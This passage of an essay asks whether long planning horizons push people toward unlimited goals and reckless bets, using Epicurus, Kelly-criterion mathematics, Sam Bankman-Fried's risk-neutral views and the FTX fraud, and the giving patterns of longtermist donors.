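Carlsmith does not claim that most people would diverge this far. He thinks many would make a much better future than an AI with an arbitrary goal. But he warns against assuming that reflection would make people's values converge, or that their selfish wants would be satisfied and more generous ones would then guide their choices. Both are convenient claims about human psychology, and he thinks they need evidence.

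Epicurus, who taught philosophy in Athens around 300 BC, expected reflection to make people want less. He thought some desires were natural and necessary, such as the desire for water when thirsty. Others, such as the desire for expensive food, were natural but unnecessary, and a third kind came only from empty opinion. An ancient commentator gave the desire for crowns and statues as examples of the third kind. Epicurus taught that the wealth nature requires is limited and easy to get, but that the wealth people want because of empty opinion has no limit. A person who understood this would lose many of her open-ended wants.

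He also denied that a longer life would give such a person more to want. He argued that once pain has gone, pleasure can vary but cannot increase, so endless time contains no more pleasure than limited time. This contradicts the argument's third premise. His view is also hard to believe, since most people would think eighty happy years better than forty.

Epicurus was mainly concerned with a person's own peace of mind, and reflection may have a different effect on what we want for other people. Someone who thinks carefully about her own life may realise that she needs very little, but find much more that she wants to do when she thinks as carefully about malaria. Longtermists may therefore live modestly and still have an open-ended goal.

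Epicurus made plans for after his death. In his will he left his garden in Athens to trustees so that his followers could go on studying there, but he did not ask the trustees to enlarge it. He also set aside income for a yearly celebration of his birthday and a monthly gathering.

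## How committed longtermists have behaved

If value has no upper limit, a longtermist should in theory be willing to stake everything on a small chance of an enormous future. A few people with views like this have controlled billions of dollars, and one of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, gambled and lost. We can't count his case as evidence about long planning horizons until we know whether they make people more willing to gamble.

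### A favourable bet, many times over

Suppose a gambler has a 60 percent chance of doubling whatever she stakes and a 40 percent chance of losing it. If she stakes everything ten times in a row, she multiplies her expected wealth by 6.2. But she has only a 0.6 percent chance of winning all ten rounds, and otherwise she loses everything.

Under the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, she stakes 20 percent of her wealth each time, and her wealth typically grows by about 2 percent a round. Here is what happens over 100 rounds if she stakes different shares. The typical result is the one with 60 wins.

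| Share staked each round | Average final wealth | Typical final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 times the start | 4.5 times the start |
| 20% | 50 times | 7.5 times |
| 40% | 2,200 times | 0.8 times |
| 100% | 83 million times | Nothing |

The huge averages in the last two rows come from lucky runs that very few gamblers would ever have.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) describes a long dispute about this rule. Kelly reasoned that over many rounds the share of wins will almost certainly be close to 60 percent, so the gambler should pick the stake that does best in that case. Paul Samuelson objected, most famously in 1979, that fast long-run growth is not everyone's goal. Someone may care so much about an unlikely outcome, good or bad, that she should bet with it in mind. He says in *The backward art of investing money* that only people who value wealth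 by its logarithm (η = 1) should try to maximise long-run growth.

Defenders of Kelly mostly accept this. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and illustrates one of them with a simulation. An investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 percent of the stake. In 1,000 trials, the Kelly rule produced a median of about $17,000, and 166 trials ended above $100,000, but the worst ended with $18. Staking half as much each time produced a median of about $8,000 and a worst result of $145. Even after 700 bets, which rule is better depends on how the investor feels about those possible outcomes.

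### Why the horizon drops out

Suppose η is constant, so that utility is $w^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$, and let $x_t$ be the factor by which round $t$ multiplies the gambler's wealth. If the rounds are independent and she stakes a set share in each, her expected utility after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{w_0^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\;E\left[x_1^{1-\eta}\right]E\left[x_2^{1-\eta}\right]\cdots E\left[x_T^{1-\eta}\right]$$

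Each round has its own factor, so she can choose the best stake for one round without knowing how many others there will be. For the 60/40 bet, the best share $f$ satisfies

$$\frac{1+f}{1-f}=1.5^{1/\eta}$$

and $T$ does not appear in it. She should stake 10 percent if η = 2, 20 percent if η = 1 and 38 percent if η = 0.5, whether she plans for ten rounds or ten thousand. Only if her value is linear (η = 0) should she stake everything, and then she should do so even if there is just one round.

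Samuelson proved a result of this kind in 1969 for an investor who also spends part of her wealth each year. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, confirmed it for someone who can adjust her investments continuously. If risky assets return $a$ on average, safe ones return $r$, and $\sigma$ measures how much the risky return varies, she should keep this share of her wealth in risky assets:

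$$\frac{a-r}{\eta\,\sigma^2}$$

With an extra return of 5 percent a year, a σ of 20 percent and η = 2, the share is 62.5 percent, whether the investor has five years ahead of her or forty. Her horizon does affect how much of her wealth she spends each year.

The villagers with the coal became bolder as their horizon grew because spreading a fixed store over more winters moved them down to the nearly straight part of their utility curve. When η is constant, relative risk aversion is the same at every point on the curve, so spreading wealth more thinly does not change how willing people are to take risks. Merton's result also requires returns that are independent from one period to the next, and a person whose wages can make up for early losses may reasonably take more risk when she is young. So a long horizon can affect risk-taking, but it does not generally push people towards staking everything.

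Eden and her co-authors offer another interpretation of η. Over a long horizon, someone with constant η bets as though a particular share of wins were certain, and that share usually differs from the likely one. In the 60/40 bet, a person with η = 0.5 stakes as much as a Kelly bettor who expected to win 69 percent of the time. With η = 2, the figure is 55 percent, and with linear value it is 100 percent.

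They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, a person with constant η would refuse to give up even a tiny part of her growth rate to learn in advance how many good and bad years were coming. She already bets on the share of wins that matters most to her expected utility, so the forecast adds too little to justify permanently slower growth. Over shorter periods, the forecast might be quite valuable.

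A person can also value gains linearly and still be careful. Eden and colleagues consider someone whose utility is $w-1/w$, where $w$ is her wealth. When she is very rich, doubling her wealth almost exactly doubles her utility, but her utility falls without limit as her wealth approaches zero. By their method, she would stake about 37 percent of her wealth on each bet in a long series of 60/40 bets, while someone with linear utility would stake 100 percent. Longtermists who think extinction is by far the worst outcome might find this utility function closer to their views than a linear one.

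### Bankman-Fried's case for betting more

Sam Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. He planned to give away nearly all the money he made, and by early 2022 he was the largest source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects.

*A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) reproduces part of a December 2020 Twitter thread in which Bankman-Fried explained his attitude to risk. He imagined a bet that wins 10 percent of the time but pays 10,000 times the stake. Someone with $100,000 who followed the Kelly rule would stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would probably stake about $50,000, because his utility function was "closer to linear" than logarithmic.

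His reason was that one donor's money is a tiny part of what the world spends. If value depends on the logarithm of total spending, and that total is in the trillions, a further million is worth almost as much as the million before it. The cathedral builder gets nearly constant returns for the same reason. The argument is sound if the donor cares about the world's total and the rest of the world spends its money on the same things she does. If she funds a neglected cause whose budget is a few million dollars, the returns on her gifts could diminish quite soon.

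The bet he described was also much more cautious than his theory. If η is constant, staking half of one's wealth on those odds implies an η of about 0.76, which is closer to logarithmic utility than to linear. Someone with η = 0.5 would stake more than 99 percent of their wealth.

Bankman-Fried went further in an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists. He and the interviewer agreed that money can only improve a person's own life so much, but that doing good has no such limit. He guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it. The interviewer concluded that an altruist should be close to risk-neutral, and much more open than other people to a gamble that turns $10 billion into either $20 billion or nothing. Bankman-Fried answered, "Completely agree." He said that when he started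 FTX, he gave it a 20 percent chance of any success but thought it was worth trying because the possible profits were so large.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about everyone's welfare. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that one should. Cowen then offered him the garden collector's bet, over and over, with the Earth as the stake. Winning would create a second Earth, and losing would make everything disappear. Bankman-Fried asked whether humanity could have settled the second Earth anyway and how anyone could be sure of the terms, but he set those doubts aside and accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

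This is a clear statement of linear value, and he did not rest it on a long horizon.

### The fall of FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Associated Press article *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) puts customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion, using the trial judge's figures. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had taken customers' money to cover losses at Alameda. A jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

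On 12 June 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, he could still ask all the court's active judges or the Supreme Court to take the case, and he was seeking a pardon from President Trump. Without a pardon, he becomes eligible for release in 2044.

Haghani and White, writing within weeks of the collapse, thought that his near-indifference to risk might explain his rise and fall better than anything else. They had never met anyone else who made important financial decisions that way. They guessed that most affluent people would put between 0.1 and 1 percent of their wealth into an investment with a 1 percent chance of a 10,000-fold return, whereas someone who valued every extra dollar equally would put in everything. Such a person will almost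 surely go bust before long, even without cryptocurrency, because ordinary stock options offer plenty of opportunities to do so.

But the two specified that they meant what he did with his own money. Linear value can explain why someone would stake his entire fortune, but not why he would stake his customers' savings after telling them the money was safe. A consistent utilitarian would have had to count the customers' losses, although he might have persuaded himself that the expected good was larger.

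Much of the record on Sam Bankman-Fried fits a simpler explanation than longtermism, since many people with no theory of value have also used clients' money to hide losses. The appeals court said he used FTX as a "personal piggy bank" for real estate, political contributions and investments. The trial judge said he knew his conduct was wrong and made a very bad bet on not getting caught. The political contributions and investments might have been part of a plan to do good, but the real estate is harder to explain that way.

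The blog post *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) raises a different doubt. His foundation funded several causes, whereas a truly risk-neutral donor would find the best one and give it everything. This objection is weaker if each cause has diminishing returns, because even a risk-neutral donor should move on to the second-best cause once the best one has enough money. His $100 billion estimate likewise assumed there were many different problems to spend it on.

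Overconfidence could also have produced this behaviour. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bankman-Fried put the chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion at under 10 percent, and the chance of more than $50 billion at about half. FTX failed seven months later. His lawyers wanted to show at trial that he had believed FTX could cover its customers' withdrawals. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) explains that this would not have helped him, because in law he defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money, however strongly he believed that he might return it. His belief matters a great deal for our question, though, because if he thought ruin was unlikely, his behaviour doesn't show that he was willing to accept it.

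A Kelly bettor who wrongly thinks she has a 95 percent chance of winning each 60/40 bet will stake 90 percent of her wealth every time and typically lose about two-fifths of her wealth each round. Anyone watching would think she values money almost linearly, but she values it logarithmically and has the odds wrong.

The idea of linear value probably influenced him. He defended it for years when he had no obvious need to, and it fits his decision to start FTX when he thought the company would probably fail. It is much less clear that the idea explains the fraud. The three explanations are also compatible, since someone who believes in taking huge risks and overrates his chances may be more easily tempted to gamble with other people's money.

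None of them involves patience. FTX went from its founding to bankruptcy in under four years. Bankman-Fried hoped to be giving away billions of dollars a year within five to ten years, and he told Cowen that if the next few decades were crucial, encouraging births would matter less because the effects would take about 25 years to arrive. He was open to discounting later effects for practical reasons like this, which doesn't necessarily mean he cared less about later people. Someone planning to build a fortune over a century would have had much more reason than he did to protect the first billion dollars.

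Bankman-Fried's fame also depended on luck. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked whether risk-neutral philanthropists would eventually be the richest people, he thought that people who wanted to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful and perhaps also the least successful. The 60/40 bet shows why. If 1,000 people stake everything ten times, about six of them will have 1,024 times their starting wealth, far more than any Kelly bettor could have, and the rest will have nothing. After another ten rounds, probably none of the six will have anything left. Someone who looks for committed longtermists among billionaires is therefore likely to find people who took such bets and haven't lost yet.

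### Donors who wait and donors who spread their money

Philip Trammell, the economist who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, has modeled how philanthropists might behave when they care about the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest version of his model, the patient donors spend nothing at first. They know the impatient donors will pay for the early work, so they invest their own money until those donors have run out of theirs.

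Even without other donors, patience can delay giving for a very long time. Under the savings formula from Ramsey's problem, a donor with η = 1 gives away a share of her fund each year equal to her discount rate. Suppose two donors each have £1 million earning a 5 percent return. One discounts at 3 percent, so she gives £30,000 in the first year. The other discounts at 0.1 percent, and only because humanity might die out, so she gives £1,000. The more patient donor gives less than the other each year for about 120 years, and more after that.

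Of longtermists' plans, this one comes closest to what the argument's third premise predicts, because a patient donor whose cause can always use more money will accumulate for generations. But she has no reason to gamble the fund away on the 60/40 bet, which would leave nothing for the later years she is waiting for.

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, opened a Patient Philanthropy Fund on this reasoning in 2021. Its managers can invest for decades or centuries until an unusually good giving opportunity comes up. The fund has attracted little money compared with what longtermist donors spend each year. Many of these donors think the greatest dangers will come within decades, and if so, someone who gives every century equal weight should spend now. Others presumably doubt that a fund can keep its purpose and its assets for that long, and the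 history of Franklin's and Holdeen's trusts gives them good reason to.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been a far larger funder of longtermist work. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has distributed more than $4 billion, but only part of that has gone to reducing risks to the long-term future, with the rest going to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

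Its staff call this "worldview diversification". They treat several moral outlooks as plausible, including one that gives overwhelming weight to future people and one that focuses on people alive today, and they set money aside for each. If they instead gave each outlook a probability and added up the expected lives, the outlook that counts trillions of future people would probably receive nearly all the money. One reason they don't do this is that each area has diminishing returns, which a risk-neutral donor would also recognise. But they also think no single outlook should determine the whole budget when they might be wrong about it, and this second reason does depart from maximising a total.

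Moskovitz and Tuna intend to spend their fortune within their lifetimes, so they are not trying to build the largest possible fund. As with the closure of the Gates Foundation, this does not prove impatience. They have had well over a decade, expert advice and a strong interest in the far future, but they have not sought double-or-nothing bets.

Most longtermists have no fortune to gamble with, so we learn more about them from surveys. The psychologists Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law and Liane Young found that people who agree strongly with longtermist ideas express more concern than others do for people in the far future and for distant strangers alive now. They seem to have wide sympathies in general, not just long horizons. However, these surveys measure concern for people, not a desire for as many people as possible to exist.

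In a survey of effective altruists, many of whom are longtermists, the research group Rethink Priorities found that the median respondent gave about 3 percent of their income in 2018. Many respondents were students or had just started work, and some contribute through their careers instead of donating. Even so, 3 percent is modest for people who mostly believe that a donation can do an enormous amount of good.

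### What holds them back

Some longtermists follow what philosophers call side constraints, which are rules, such as those against lying and stealing, that they will not break for any expected gain. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future*, before FTX collapsed, that calculations which seem to justify harmful acts are almost never correct in practice. Someone who accepts this can refuse to use customers' deposits and still have an open-ended goal, because a rule against stealing limits how she gets resources without limiting how much she seeks.

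Reputation restrains even people who care only about results. After the collapse, 80,000 Hours added a note above its interview with Bankman-Fried saying it no longer endorsed presenting him as a positive example. When one donor's ruin damages other donors, the total loss is larger than his own. Suppose he stakes $10 billion on the 60/40 bet, which has an expected profit of $2 billion. If losing would also cost other donors more than $5 billion in lost trust and gifts, the bet is a bad one even if every dollar does the same amount of good. A longer planning horizon strengthens this restraint, because a reputation is worth more to someone who expects to need it for longer.

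Moral uncertainty restrains people less reliably. Someone who gives weight to several moral theories may still act as though value had no limit, unless she keeps separate budgets, much as Coefficient Giving does.

Longtermists also have children, friends and rent to pay, and they get tired. Bankman-Fried took the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016, which asks people to give at least 10 percent of their income for the rest of their working lives. Many people who sign it think that their donations could do far more good than their own spending, and still keep the other 90 percent. Someone who had only the longtermist goal would keep no more than she needed to go on working. Most longtermists want many other things too, and because the longtermist goal is fairly expensive to satisfy, those other wants limit how far they pursue it.

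These other wants and the rules against lying and stealing don't depend on discounting the future. If these wants and rules are what restrain longtermists, the argument's second premise is wrong about the people who have tried hardest to stop discounting. But we can't rule out that some of them reject pure time preference in theory and are still impatient in their daily lives, for example by putting off opening a pension.

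### A small group that chose itself

Even the best-documented longtermists are a poor sample. They include perhaps a dozen or two large donors, many of whom know each other and read the same books. A single major fraud or careful foundation can change our impression of the whole group.

People also become longtermists because the ideas appeal to them. Cowen mentions that Bankman-Fried was arguing with his mother at 14 about the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of barely happy people would be better than a smaller one of very happy people. He was evidently drawn to adding up welfare long before he had money to invest for the future. If people who already want as much total good as possible are more likely to become longtermists, we will find open-ended goals among longtermists whether or not long horizons produce such goals.

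Researchers could learn more by following people from before they encounter longtermism until some years afterwards, and recording what they want, how they save and which bets they accept. But people who become longtermists may accept all of its assumptions at about the same time, which would make the effect of patience hard to isolate. To isolate it, researchers would need to find people who had stopped discounting the future without accepting the other assumptions. They might look among foresters or parents of young children instead of effective altruists.
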